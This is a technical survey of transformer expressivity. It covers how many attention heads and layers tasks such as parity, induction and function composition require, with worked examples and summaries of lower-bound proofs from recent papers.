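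The construction puts one root of a polynomial between each pair of neighbouring counts where the answer changes, then uses partial fractions as in the XOR example. The lower bound starts from any polynomial that gives the right signs. Averaging it over all reorderings of the bits produces a polynomial in $c$ alone, which has to cross zero at every change. *Formally Verified Autoresearch* proves this for models with positional encodings, so the encodings save no heads on symmetric functions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol derived the normal form, the degree bound and the symmetric count in about nine and a half hours without human input, and the proof-checking language Lean verified them.

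Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, independently found the same count without positional encodings. They also considered replacing the linear read-out with a polynomial of degree $D$. The number of heads times $D$ must then be at least the threshold degree, and for symmetric functions any combination that meets this bound works. For example, parity of twelve bits takes twelve heads with a linear read-out and four with a cubic one.

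For functions that are not symmetric, threshold degree can be too low. The known example has ten bits in two groups of five. Write each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, and call the results $s_1, \dots, s_5$ and $t_1, \dots, t_5$. The function is 1 when

$$(s_1 + \dots + s_5)(t_1 + \dots + t_5) - 3(s_1t_1 + \dots + s_5t_5) > 0$$

This polynomial has degree two, and the threshold degree is exactly two, but two heads are not enough. Clearing the denominators of two heads produces a sum of two products of affine functions, so the coefficients of the terms $s_it_j$ form a 5 × 5 matrix of rank at most four. The function needs rank five. If $t_j$ is the only $t$ equal to −1, the expression above reduces to $6s_j$, so the model's answer has to follow $s_j$ alone, and no matrix of rank four can satisfy this for all five values of $j$. The function therefore needs at least three heads.

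### Tasks that contain a parity

The lower bound for parity matters more because the same obstruction appears in tasks that look like ordinary lookups.

In the Endpoint Selection Problem, the input names an arc of a directed graph by its two endpoints $u$ and $v$, followed by a selector (1 or 2) and a fixed query token. The model must output $u$ if the selector is 1 and $v$ if it is 2. *Two (narrow) Heads Are Better than (an Arbitrarily Wide) One* (Tesfaye, Kujawa and colleagues, 2026) proves that a one-layer attention-only model with a single head cannot do this if the graph contains a cycle, however wide the model is, but that one with two heads can at a small constant width.

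The smallest cycle, two nodes $a$ and $b$ joined by arcs in both directions, shows why. Selector 1 gives $a$ for the arc $ab$ and $b$ for the arc $ba$, and selector 2 gives the other endpoint in each case, so the answer is the XOR of the arc's direction and the selector. In a graph without cycles, one head is enough. The nodes can be numbered so that every arc runs from a lower number to a higher one. Each endpoint then adds a large amount to its own score, and the selector adds a smaller amount to each node's score that falls with the node's number for selector 1 and rises with it for selector 2.

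Rajaraman and colleagues extended the task so that the parity of $k$ selector bits picks the endpoint, and proved that this takes exactly $k + 1$ heads. They also found parity inside the multi-hop induction task. In the string `a 1 b 0 ? a ?`, the final token is `?`, the earlier `?` is followed by `a`, and the earlier `a` is followed by `1`, so two hops give `1`. Swapping the first `1` and `0` flips the answer, and so does replacing the second `a` with `b`, so the answer is the XOR of these two choices. Longer strings like this show that $m$ hops take at least $m$ heads in one layer. The best known constructions use a number of heads exponential in $m$, so the number that multi-hop induction requires is still unknown.

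These results depend on the fixed query token. Hsu and Xu point out that one head can solve the Endpoint Selection Problem if the model gives its answer at the selector's position, because the head's query can then depend on the selector. One head can also compute XOR if the second bit is the query. Suppose the first position scores +5 if the two bits are equal and −5 if they differ, while the second position scores 0. The first position's value is 0 for a 0 and 1 for a 1, and the second position's value is 3 for a 0 and 2 for a 1. The outputs are then about 0.02 for 00, 1.01 for 11, 1.99 for 01 and 2.99 for 10, so a threshold of 1.5 separates equal bits from unequal ones.

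It is therefore a mistake to apply "one head cannot compute XOR" to a language model, whose last token usually varies. For longer strings, reading from the last bit saves at most one head. When that bit is fixed to 0, the query is constant again, so the model has to compute the parity of the remaining $n - 1$ bits under the original conditions.

### What width and precision can buy

In a model like this, the function depends on the weights only through the inner products of each token's embedding with each head's query vector and read-out direction. Any set of lower-dimensional vectors with the same inner products computes the same function. Rajaraman and colleagues conclude that, for a yes-or-no answer, $k$ heads never need embeddings with more than $2k + 1$ dimensions, however long the input. Three heads, for example, need at most seven dimensions.

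The companion result for precision is much weaker in practice. Any function that $k$ heads can compute has a version with rational weights of bounded length, so infinite precision isn't needed. But the bound grows exponentially with the number of heads times the input length, so we can't conclude much from it about whether 16 bits are enough. Together the two results are called the compactness theorem, and their main use is to show that no amount of either resource lets $k$ heads match $k + 1$ heads on parity.

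On other tasks, extra width can replace a head. Hsu and Xu consider a layer whose output must let one linear classifier read off the smallest number in a list and another the largest. With two heads and numbers up to 100 million, each head needs value vectors of 148 entries, all +1 or −1. For a list of 100,000 such numbers, a single head would need roughly 10,000 bits per value vector, as extra width or extra precision. This result is about how many bits one head needs, whereas the parity bound is an impossibility result. The two are easy to confuse when both are presented as reasons why transformers need several heads.

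### Functions in general

With enough heads, one attention layer can compute any function of $n$ bits. Any such function is a sum of products of bits with integer coefficients. XOR, for example, is $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$. Rajaraman and colleagues assign one head to each product, which takes at most $2^n$ heads.

The head for a product such as $x_1x_2$ detects whether both bits are 1 by having the query token attend mostly to itself unless one of them is 0. Before normalization, the query token gets weight $e^{-R/2}$ for a large $R$, and each of the two bits gets weight 1 if it is 0 and $e^{-R}$ if it is 1. All other bits get next to nothing. If both bits are 1, nearly all the attention stays on the query token, whose value is 1. If either bit is 0, nearly all the attention goes to positions whose value is 0. $R$ has to grow in proportion to $n$ because the coefficients can be large and would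 otherwise magnify the small errors.

Most functions need almost that many heads. A $k$-head model has on the order of $kn$ parameters that matter, and its outputs on all $2^n$ inputs are given by the signs of polynomials in those parameters. A theorem of Warren limits the number of possible sign patterns to about $2^{kn^2}$, up to a constant in the exponent. Since there are $2^{2^n}$ functions, almost all of them need at least on the order of $2^n/n^2$ heads. For 20 bits, that is a few thousand times an unknown constant, while the construction above uses up to about a million.

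The argument counts functions without giving an example of one that needs exponentially many heads, and nobody has yet found an explicit family that does. Parity, the standard hard case, needs only $n$ heads.

### Adding a feed-forward block

Parity was a problem for theories of transformers well before anyone counted heads, and the published results concern several different models:

| Model, answering in one pass | Parity of $n$ bits |
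|---|---|
| Unique hard attention, any fixed number of layers | fails for long inputs |
| One softmax layer, no feed-forward block | takes exactly $n$ heads |
| One softmax layer with a feed-forward block, all of fixed size | fails for long inputs |
| One softmax layer, one head, $n$ hidden units | works at that length |
| Two softmax layers, positional encoding $i/n$ | works at every length |
| Four softmax layers, encoding independent of $n$ | works at every length |

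Hahn proved the hard-attention result in 2020 using random restriction, which fixes most of the input bits at random until the positions the heads read no longer depend on the bits left free. The output then doesn't depend on some free bit, so it can't be parity, which depends on every bit. Chiang and Cholak's two-layer construction in the table avoids this limit by using soft attention.

For a fixed $n$, a feed-forward block makes the head count irrelevant. One head with equal attention weights outputs the fraction of ones, $t = c/n$. For three bits, a block with three hidden units computes

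$$\mathrm{ReLU}(3t) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3t - 1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3t - 2)$$

which is 0, 1, 0 and 1 as $c$ goes from 0 to 3. Each extra bit takes one more hidden unit. A layer with 100 hidden units and one head can therefore represent 100-bit parity, which would take 100 heads without the block, though whether training finds such weights is a separate matter.

A layer of fixed size cannot compute parity once $n$ is large enough, even with a feed-forward block, which is the one-layer limit from the opening section. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove this using average sensitivity, the expected number of bits in a random input that would change the answer if flipped alone. Each head is still a ratio of affine functions, and a feed-forward block of fixed size combines these ratios in a fixed number of steps. The answer therefore depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials whose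 degrees do not grow with $n$. By a theorem of Kane, the sign of such a polynomial has average sensitivity at most about $\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors, while parity has average sensitivity $n$. There is little room to improve the bound, because one head can compute majority, whose average sensitivity is also of order $\sqrt{n}$. At 10,000 bits, the average sensitivity of majority is about 80 and that of parity is 10,000.

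That proof doesn't show how fast the layer has to grow, but *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (Hsu, 2026) gives a minimum rate. If a ratio of polynomials of degree $p$ processes the heads' output, the number of heads times $p$ must be at least $n/4$. For a ReLU network with $\ell$ layers of $m$ units, the number of heads times $m^\ell$ must be at least nearly proportional to $n$. This second bound assumes that $\ell$ is constant, that the weights and head outputs are suitably scaled, and that the margin between the two answers shrinks no faster than a power of $n$. These bounds allow extra hidden units to make up for fewer heads, but a one-layer model still needs more of one or the other as inputs get longer.

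Transformers with more layers can compute parity without needing so many heads. The four-layer construction by Kozachinskiy and colleagues needs no layer normalisation and works under a causal mask. Its early layers estimate the number of ones, and its last attention step concentrates on the position whose index equals that number. Even positions have the value +1 and odd positions −1, so the value at that position gives the parity. Because this works only when a small share of the bits are ones, the first layer splits the string into a fixed number of sparser strings, and the last feed-forward block combines their parities. Two layers are the minimum, but the known two-layer constructions need either the $i/n$ encoding or hard attention.

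### Inspecting heads one at a time

Part of this theory began with the one-layer transformer from the opening section, which was trained on modular addition. A linear probe (a linear classifier fitted to a model's internal vectors) recovered parity weakly from single heads and clearly from their sum. The one-head theorem makes the weak single-head results unsurprising, because a linear probe on one head can express only weighted votes. Such a probe can still be partly right, since a weighted vote classifies three of the four XOR strings correctly. The match with the theorem is loose, because the theorem is about bits and the network's inputs were numbers.

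The two XOR heads in the table above illustrate a problem that might arise when studying a real network. As the number of ones rises, head 1's output falls from 4.75 to 2.25 and head 2's rises from −4.375 to −2.188, so each looks like a crude counter of ones. Deleting head 2 makes the score positive for every string, so the model always answers "even", while deleting head 1 makes it always answer "odd". These deletions would show that both heads matter but would not suggest XOR. Failing to find a feature by probing each head separately is therefore poor evidence that the layer does not compute it. The remedy is to probe the sum of the heads as well.

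The theorems are also useful when a trained layer uses more heads than it needs. OR needs only one head, so if a layer spreads it over four, the explanation has to come from training rather than the architecture.

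## What can replace extra heads

A result about single-head transformers applies to a multi-head model only if something else can replace the extra heads. Additional layers can always replace them. Wider heads and larger feed-forward blocks can too, but they sometimes have to be enormous.

### More layers

A layer with $h$ heads and vectors of $d$ numbers can be replaced by $h$ layers of one head each if every position gets $d$ extra slots that start empty. Layer 1 runs a copy of head 1, which reads only the original slots and adds its output to the extra ones. Layer 2 does the same with head 2, and so on. In all but the last of these layers, the feed-forward block has zero weights, so the residual connection carries everything past it unchanged.

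After $h$ layers, the extra slots contain the sum of the head outputs. The last feed-forward block adds that sum to the original vector, applies the original feed-forward computation, and sets the extra slots to zero so they can be reused. Adding the sum and clearing the slots takes $2d$ more hidden units, because a ReLU network copies a number $s$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-s)$. Yang and colleagues use the same identity to cancel residual connections.

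The extra slots are necessary because a head that overwrote the original vector would change what the next head reads. For example, on the string 00, the construction applied to the two XOR heads from the previous section has layer 1 write 4.750 into the query token's empty slot and layer 2 add −4.375, which leaves the same +0.375 as before.

*Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this simulation for cross-attention, where one sequence attends to another. Its construction gives each head its own slot, so the width grows with the number of heads. The shared slot above keeps the width at $2d$ because the heads all read the same input. When heads have separate inputs, the vectors must hold all of those inputs at once, and the construction in *Two Heads Are Better than One* (2025) uses a width proportional to the total number of heads.

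The main cost is depth. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads becomes one with 144 layers, so whether a single-head result transfers depends on how it treats depth:

| Single-head result | What follows for several heads |
|---|---|
| Some $L$-layer model computes $f$ | An $L$-layer multi-head model can too, if one head per layer is as wide |
| No model with a constant number of layers computes $f$, at any width | No model with a constant number of layers and heads can |
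| No $L$-layer model computes $f$ | Nothing about $L$ layers with several heads |

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu et al., 2024) uses the simulation correctly. The paper defines its model with one head, and its version of the AC0 limit on constant-precision transformers holds for any constant number of layers. Simulating a constant number of heads multiplies the number of layers by a constant, so the limit also covers multi-head models. The same argument would fail for "one layer cannot compute XOR", which is true for one head and false for two. It also fails when the number of heads grows with the input. For example, the simulation turns the $n$-head parity layer into $n$ layers, although four layers are enough for parity.

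The simulation also doesn't show the best tradeoff between heads and layers. *Exact Sequence Interpolation with Transformers* (2025) shows that sufficiently deep single-head models can fit given sequences exactly, but leaves open whether more heads would reduce the depth needed.

Heads cannot replace layers in the same way. *InfoFlow* (Yu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the task of computing the smallest value of $2(1 + x(s) \cdot x(t))$ over all pairs of positions in a sequence. Two layers of one head each can approximate this value to within $\varepsilon$ using on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ parameters. With one layer and a fixed number of heads, the number of parameters must grow as a power of $1/\varepsilon$, with an exponent that grows in proportion to the sequence length.

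### Wider heads

The first row of the table has a condition about width because most transformers split their vectors among the heads. With $h$ heads, each query and key has $d/h$ entries, which keeps the number of parameters the same for every $h$. BERT-large, a language model from 2018, has $d = 1024$ and 16 heads, so each head's queries and keys have 64 entries. A single-head construction that uses all 1,024 entries may not fit into one of these heads.

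Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020) prove in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* that a head cannot produce some patterns of attention weights on $n$ tokens if its key vectors are shorter than $n$. The head's scores form an $n \times n$ table whose rank is at most the length of those vectors. If that length is at least $n$ and the token vectors are linearly independent, the head can produce any pattern of positive attention weights with suitable query and key weights.

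Their smallest example has two tokens with the one-dimensional vectors 1 and 0. The second token's query is zero whatever the learned weights are, so its two scores are equal. It always attends half to each token and can never split its attention 3/4 to 1/4.

BERT-large was pre-trained mostly on 128-token sequences, so each head has at least as many dimensions as the sequence has tokens only when the model has 8 or fewer heads. Bhojanapalli and colleagues kept the model at 336 million parameters and found that its F1 score on SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark, fell from 90.89 with 8 heads to 90.61 with 16 and 90.45 with 32. This fits the theory, but the score fell by less than half a point even though the heads became a quarter as wide.

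The loss may be small partly because real heads do not need arbitrary patterns. Even two-dimensional keys let every position attend almost entirely to any one chosen position. If 128 keys are spaced evenly around a circle and each query points at the key it should find, that key gets the highest score. Scaling the scores so that the largest is 5,000 puts about 99.5% of the attention on it. The bottleneck matters more for attention spread irregularly over many positions, or for models that cannot produce such large scores.

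Bhojanapalli and colleagues propose choosing the head size independently of the number of heads. In their experiments, this let a model with 512-number vectors match BERT-large, which uses 1,024-number vectors.

Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, argues for splitting a resource, the total key length, among several heads. Total key length is the number of heads times the key length of each. The task has $m$ items, each related to one other item, and a head must give a high score to an item's partner whenever both appear in the input.

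One head is enough if every item has its own slot in the embedding. Each item's key can be a random signature of +1s and −1s, and its query can be its partner's signature. A matching pair then scores $d_k$, the key dimension, while other pairs score only around $\sqrt{d_k}$, so a key dimension that grows like $\log m$ can separate the matching pairs from the rest.

With fewer than $m$ slots, the embeddings overlap, and every query contains traces of other items' signatures. This noise grows with the number of relations a head stores, so spreading the relations over several heads reduces it. The benefit depends on a nonlinear step that stops the heads' noise from adding up. In Adler's main model, this step keeps only the highest score across heads. If the scores were added instead, the heads would be equivalent to one head with longer keys.

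In Adler's experiments on this model, the best number of heads grew linearly with $m/d$, where $m$ is the number of items and $d$ is the embedding width. The total key length required grew like $m \log m / d$, so the best size of each head hardly changed. Several heads still had an advantage in a full one-layer transformer block with embeddings from the language model GPT-2. But the rule is hard to apply to a trained language model, because nobody can count the relations that one of its layers stores.

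Two experiments support the link to the softmax. Adler reports that when Zhong and colleagues trained GPT-2 at a fixed width in 2025, reducing the number of heads hurt softmax attention but helped a linear variant. In *SimA* (2022), an image classifier's accuracy dropped from 79.8% to 77.0% when it had one head instead of six, while a version that normalises queries and keys and has no softmax lost only 0.4 points. *SimA* offers a different explanation, that one large entry in the queries or keys can dominate a softmax head's scores, and that several heads limit its effect to one head. These results do not settle which explanation is right.

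### Larger feed-forward blocks

Without a feed-forward block, a transformer with too few heads for parity cannot compute it even with unlimited width and precision, by the compactness theorem. With a feed-forward block, a single head can in principle be enough for almost anything. Yun and colleagues proved in 2020 that transformers can approximate any continuous function between sequences of a fixed length to any accuracy. Kajitsuka and Sato later showed that one self-attention layer with low-rank weight matrices is enough. Similar universality theorems cover transformers with frozen query and key weights.

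Theorems of this kind can obscure how large the feed-forward block must be. It may have to act as a lookup table for the whole input, as in the earlier one-head construction for Boolean functions. For ten numbers between 0 and 1, each rounded to the nearest tenth, the table has more than ten billion entries, and each additional number multiplies its size by about ten.

Yu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation*, prove that some such growth is unavoidable when a one-layer model has too few heads. Their target functions combine $D$ features, each of which is the minimum of some smooth function over at least a quarter of the positions. For example, the largest number in a list plus the smallest has $D = 2$, because a maximum is a minimum with its sign reversed. The threshold is $D$ heads:

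- With $D$ heads and only two dimensions per head, a number of parameters of order $1/\varepsilon^{\gamma}$ achieves error $\varepsilon$. The exponent $\gamma$ reflects how hard the component functions are for an ordinary network and does not depend on the sequence length $T$.
- With $s < D$ heads of dimension $n$, the number of parameters must be at least of order $1/\varepsilon^{k}$, where

$$k = \frac{T/4 - s - D + 1}{(n+1)s + 1} - 1$$

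For the largest-plus-smallest task with one head of dimension 2, $k = 6.5$ at 128 tokens, so halving the permitted error multiplies the minimum number of parameters by about 90. With two heads, the factor is $2^{\gamma}$ at every length. But the bound weakens quickly for wider heads. With $n = 64$, $k$ is negative at 128 tokens, so the bound gives no constraint, and $k$ is only about 2.9 at 1,024 tokens. As a rough rule, the bound is useful only when the heads' combined width is well below a quarter of the sequence length.

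The proof finds a feature whose region of interest no head focuses on. Among the many sequences that differ only in that region, two must produce nearly the same vector after attention, even though their correct answers differ by at least $3\varepsilon$. The feed-forward block must be extremely steep to separate them, and because the theorem caps every weight at 1, only a large block can be that steep. Without that cap, a small block with huge weights might be steep enough, but it would need much greater precision.

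Yu and colleagues tested the threshold on a task with $D = 4$. The input was a list of random four-number vectors, and the answer was the sum of four maxima, each taken along a different direction. One-layer models with up to three heads did worse on longer lists. With four heads, the error fell to around one part in a million and no longer grew with list length. These are the best results over several random seeds, so they are better evidence of what the models can represent than of what a typical training run finds. The trend was similar when the total width stayed at about 32 for every head count, so extra parameters do not explain it.

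The evidence on real data is weaker. The dependence on length disappeared at about 12 heads for a text-retrieval task and at about 10 for image classification. But each added head also made these models wider, and because $D$ is unknown for both tasks, the observed thresholds can't be checked against it. Yu and colleagues also conjecture that in deeper models the product of layers and heads must be at least $D$ for the dependence to disappear. In their two-layer models on the synthetic task, it disappeared when the product reached $D$, as the layer simulation would suggest.

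Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2022) prove in *MEGA* that one head is as expressive as several if a gate multiplies each entry of its output by a number computed from the input. If the single head outputs (2, −1) and the multi-head layer would output (3, 4), a gate of (1.5, −4) fixes the difference. But in the theorem the gate can differ for every input, and the gating network is assumed to be able to approximate any function. Here too, the computation may have only moved, because the gating network may have to compute everything the missing heads would have computed. The single-head MEGA model beat standard transformers on several benchmarks, but it also contains a moving average over earlier positions, which may account for much of the gain.

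### Comparisons at equal size

The best evidence for single-head networks comes from Liu, Liu and Han (2021), in *Multi-head or Single-head?*. They rearranged the heads of standard models into much deeper stacks, with one 64-dimensional head per layer and proportionally smaller feed-forward blocks. Parameter counts stayed within 1% of the originals. The table compares their results with those above that kept depth constant.

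| Model and measure | More heads per layer | Fewer heads per layer |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, SQuAD 2.0 F1 | 12 layers × 12 heads: 80.4 | 144 layers × 1 head: 82.5 |
| BERT-large, SQuAD 2.0 F1 | 24 × 16: 84.3 | 384 × 1: 85.7 |
| English–German translation, BLEU | 6 + 6 layers × 8: 27.9 | 48 + 48 layers × 1: 28.4 |
| BERT-large, SQuAD F1 | 24 × 32: 90.45 | 24 × 8: 90.89 |
| Image classifier, accuracy | 6 heads: 79.8% | 1 head: 77.0% |

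Models with one head per layer outperformed multi-head models when extra layers replaced the removed heads, but did worse at the same depth. Liu and colleagues argue that a head can build on the output of heads in earlier layers, but not on that of heads in its own layer. The deep networks were also hard to train. Two of the three failed to converge until Liu and colleagues changed the initialisation, and the deep translation model trained at about half the speed of the shallow one. They conclude that the main advantage of multiple heads is stable training, which is a claim about optimisation rather than expressivity.

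Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2025), in *Beyond Parallelism*, found the opposite on toy sequence-manipulation tasks, where multi-head models beat single-head models with the same total number of parameters. The paper's theory treats each head as a fixed graph along which information flows. If one head passes information from position A to position B and another from B to C, two steps using both heads connect A to C, but two steps using only one of them do not. This argument is less convincing for real transformers because each layer has its own weights, so a single-head model can move information from A to B in its first layer and from B to C in its second.

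### Choosing or judging a head count

When a model's depth and width are fixed, the evidence is strongest against using only one softmax head. With more than one, the exact number seems to matter much less. Quadrupling BERT-large's heads from 8 to 32 lowered its SQuAD score by less than half a point, so a few trial runs with different head counts are a better guide than any of the formulas above.

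A more specific test is to train models with different head counts on inputs of increasing length, keeping total width constant. If error rises with length only in the models with few heads, those models probably have too few. If it rises for every head count, the cause is probably something else, perhaps depth.

Whether a paper finds that heads matter can depend on what it held constant. Adding heads at a fixed size per head also widens the model, and using fewer heads per layer at a fixed total number of heads makes it deeper. Pruning experiments can also mislead, because a head that can be removed from a trained model may still have helped during training. Bhojanapalli and colleagues cite two 2019 studies in which many heads could be removed from trained models with little effect on the predictions, although the models still needed several heads during training.

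## What a second layer adds

A second layer lets a head use the outputs of heads in the first layer, whereas heads within a single layer cannot use each other's outputs. For each of the three tasks below, a one-layer transformer provably has to be large, while a two-layer transformer with one head per layer can be small.

### Induction in two steps

In the induction task, the answer for the string a b c a is b, the token after the earlier a. The first layer needs only a previous-token head. At every position, this head puts nearly all its attention on the position just before and copies that token's identity into empty slots:

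| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | b | c | a |
| Copied from the previous position | nothing | a | b | c |

The matching head in the second layer uses the token at position 4, which is a, as its query. Its keys come from the bottom row of the table, so only position 2 matches. If a match scores 10 and everything else scores 0, position 2 gets $e^{10}/(e^{10} + 3)$ of the attention, or about 99.99%. The value there is the position's own token, so the head outputs b. When a token has occurred several times, a small bonus that grows with position makes the head favor the latest match. On a b a c a, positions 2 and 4 both match, and the bonus favors position 4, so the head outputs c.

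Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, gave an explicit construction of this kind with one head per layer. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that such a construction needs no feed-forward blocks, and that the first layer can use only positions while the second uses only token similarity. According to *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), two layers are still enough when the model must match the last $k$ tokens instead of only the last one, for any $k$.

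A single layer struggles because the token to copy and the evidence for copying it are at different positions. The head has to read the token b at position 2, but the token a, which identifies position 2 as the place to read, is at position 1. In the first layer, the key at position 2 depends only on b and its position.

### Why one layer must be large

Sanford and colleagues show that a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision can solve the induction task on $n$ tokens only if $hmp$ grows at least in proportion to $n$, even with just three different symbols. In the two-layer solution, $h$ and $m$ stay constant and $p$ grows like $\log n$.

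The proof turns the transformer into a way for two people to communicate. Alice has $k$ bits, and Bob wants one of them. Only Alice may send a message, and she doesn't know which bit Bob wants, so in the worst case she must send at least $k$ bits. With a transformer that solves induction, they can build a string together. Alice's bits fill every second place. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others, and the string ends with another question mark. If Alice has 1 0 1 and Bob wants the second bit, the string is

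$$0\;\;1\;\;?\;\;0\;\;0\;\;1\;\;?$$

The correct induction answer is the token after the earlier question mark, which is Alice's second bit.

To find the transformer's answer, Bob needs each head's output at the last position, which is a sum of weighted value vectors divided by the sum of the weights. The query always comes from the same question mark, so each term in the two sums depends on a single token and its position. Alice can therefore add up the terms for her own tokens without knowing Bob's. For each head she sends a vector of $m$ numbers and one total weight, suitably rounded. Bob adds his own terms, divides, and computes the rest of the layer. Alice has sent a constant times $hmp$ bits, which must be at least $k$, and $k$ is about $n/2$.

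The argument fails for two layers, as it should. After the first layer, the vector at each of Alice's positions contains the preceding token, which is Bob's, so Alice can no longer compute her terms on her own.

The bound matters only for long inputs. The proof uses roughly $4p$ bits for each number Alice sends, where $p$ is the precision in bits. For a layer with 16 heads of 64 numbers each, as in BERT-large, and 16-bit precision, the message is about 67,000 bits. The theorem therefore rules out such a layer only for inputs longer than about 130,000 tokens. Bietti and colleagues found one-layer models hard to train on an induction task that two-layer models learned, but a shortage of bits is unlikely to explain that difficulty on short strings.

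The same kind of bound holds for other tasks. Yang and colleagues cite one for recognising balanced brackets, and *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives one for depth-first search, which follows the arcs of a graph as far as possible before backing up. To predict the next step on every directed graph with $N$ nodes, one layer needs $hmp$ of order $N^2$, while two layers need only about $N \log N$. A dense graph has on the order of $N^2$ arcs, so the one-layer requirement again grows in proportion to the input.

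### Composing two functions

Suppose a prompt states which city each person was born in and which country each city is in, then asks for the country of Turing's birth. The answer is $f(g(x))$, where $x$ is Turing, $g$ maps people to their birth cities, and $f$ maps cities to countries.

Two layers compute $f(g(x))$ in two lookups. Suppose $g$ maps the inputs 1, 2, 3 to 3, 1, 2, $f$ maps them to 2, 2, 1, and the query is $x = 1$. In the first layer, the query position attends to the first entry of $g$ and copies the 3. In the second layer, it uses that 3 to attend to the third entry of $f$ and copies the answer, 1.

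With one layer, the query position has to look in $f$ before it knows which entry it needs. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved that a layer with $H$ heads of dimension $d$ and $p$ bits of precision cannot do this reliably for functions on $n$ items if

$$H(d+1)p < n \log_2 n$$

In the proof, Faye knows $f$, Grace knows $g$ and Xavier knows $x$. Grace may tell Xavier anything, so Xavier can learn $g(x)$. Faye doesn't know $g(x)$, so she has to describe all of $f$, which takes $n \log_2 n$ bits because there are $n^n$ possible functions. But if one attention layer could compute $f(g(x))$, Faye would only have to send her share of each head's numerator and denominator, which is $H(d+1)p$ bits in total.

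The theorem also bounds the error rate. If the layer falls short by $R = n\log_2 n - H(d+1)p$ bits, it errs on at least a fraction $R/(3n \log_2 n)$ of random functions and queries. For 12 heads of 64 numbers at 16 bits, the left side of the inequality is 12,480. The theorem therefore gives no bound for 1,000 items, which need about 9,966 bits, but at 2,000 items it guarantees an error rate of at least 14%. The guaranteed rate never exceeds one third. The theorem also assumes that $f$ is random. If most cities were in the same country, Faye could describe $f$ in far fewer bits, and the bound would shrink.

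As Peng and colleagues point out, $g$ plays almost no part in the proof. The same reasoning applies to a prompt that lists birthplaces and ends with "where was Einstein born?", if the answer must appear at the last token. The last token doesn't contain Einstein's name, so with one layer, attention from that token can't use the name to look up his birthplace.

Peng and colleagues present the result as an inherent weakness of transformers and a possible cause of hallucinations, which are answers that contradict the prompt or the training data. That goes further than the theorem, which they acknowledge breaks down for several layers. They suspect that deeper models share the weakness and offer anecdotes of language models failing at composition. Those failures need another explanation, because two layers can represent the composition of two functions. (Longer chains of functions raise a separate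 question about depth.)

### Composition with infinite precision

Faye's message is short only because the model rounds its numbers. With infinite precision, one number could hold all of $f$ in its digits, as with the single head that recognised palindromes in an earlier section.

*Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues, 2025) rules out this possibility for several heads, as Kozachinskiy's earlier proof did for one. The new proof uses the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which a family of yes-or-no functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. Suppose each entry of $f$ is 1 or 2, and the question is whether the entry at address $i$ equals 1. With three addresses, the eight possible tables produce all eight patterns of answers, and with $n$ addresses the VC dimension is at least $n$.

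A one-layer transformer uses the table only through the $H(d+1)$ real numbers that its heads compute as sums. These numbers may have infinitely many digits, but extracting a chosen digit takes arithmetic. By a theorem of Goldberg and Jerrum, a family of functions with few real parameters and few arithmetic steps has a small VC dimension. At least one of the number of heads, the width and the size of the feed-forward block must therefore grow as a power of $n$. The power is unspecified, so this result gives no figure for a particular model, unlike Peng and colleagues' bound.

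Kozachinskiy explains that the method works for lookups but not for palindromes because the VC dimension of palindromes is only 1. Each right half of a string forms a palindrome with exactly one left half, so no right half can produce the answer "yes" for two different left halves.

A second layer is not known to help with every kind of composition. For example, a model might be given a table of which researchers have written papers together and asked, for every pair, whether they share a co-author. Each researcher can have many co-authors, so the first layer has no single address to pass to the next. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that one small layer cannot compute this, and they see no apparent solution with any constant number of layers.

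### The closest pair

In the task from *InfoFlow*, which an earlier section described briefly, the input is a list of $T$ three-number vectors and the target is

$$F = \min_{s,t}\; 2\,(1 + x(s) \cdot x(t))$$

For vectors of length 1, this equals the smallest value of $\lVert x(s) + x(t) \rVert^2$, the squared distance between $x(s)$ and $-x(t)$. The task is therefore to find how close any two vectors come to pointing in opposite directions.

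Two layers can find the minimum over all $T^2$ pairs by first finding the minimum for each position and then taking the smallest of those. In the first layer, position $t$ scores each position $s$ by $-x(s) \cdot x(t)$, multiplied by a large constant, so it attends almost entirely to the vector whose dot product with its own is smallest. It copies that vector, and the feed-forward block computes the dot product of the two vectors. In the second layer, a summary token attends to the position with the smallest product.

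Suppose three vectors of length 1 lie in a plane at angles of 0°, 100° and 170°. After the first layer, the three positions contain the products −0.985, −0.174 and −0.985. The second layer picks −0.985, and the model returns $2(1 - 0.985)$, or about 0.03.

As noted earlier, two layers need only on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ parameters for error $\varepsilon$. For a one-layer model with $H$ heads of dimension $n$, Yu and colleagues prove a minimum on the order of $1/\varepsilon^k$, where

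$$k = \frac{T - H - 1}{H(n+1) + 1} - 1$$

With one head of dimension 6 and 128 vectors, $k = 14.75$, so halving the permitted error multiplies the minimum number of parameters by about 28,000, compared with a factor of 2 for the two-layer model.

In one layer, the summary token's query is the same for every input, so each head always gives a particular vector the same attention score. The proof puts the vectors that determine the answer in a region that no head scores highly. The rest of the proof follows the argument for the head-count bound in the previous section.

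Like that bound, this one weakens quickly for wide heads. With 12 heads of dimension 64, $k$ is negative up to about 800 vectors and exceeds the two-layer model's exponent of 1 only above about 1,600. Both results also limit every weight to 1. The two-layer model still needs large attention scores, which come from a separate scaling factor not included in the parameter count.

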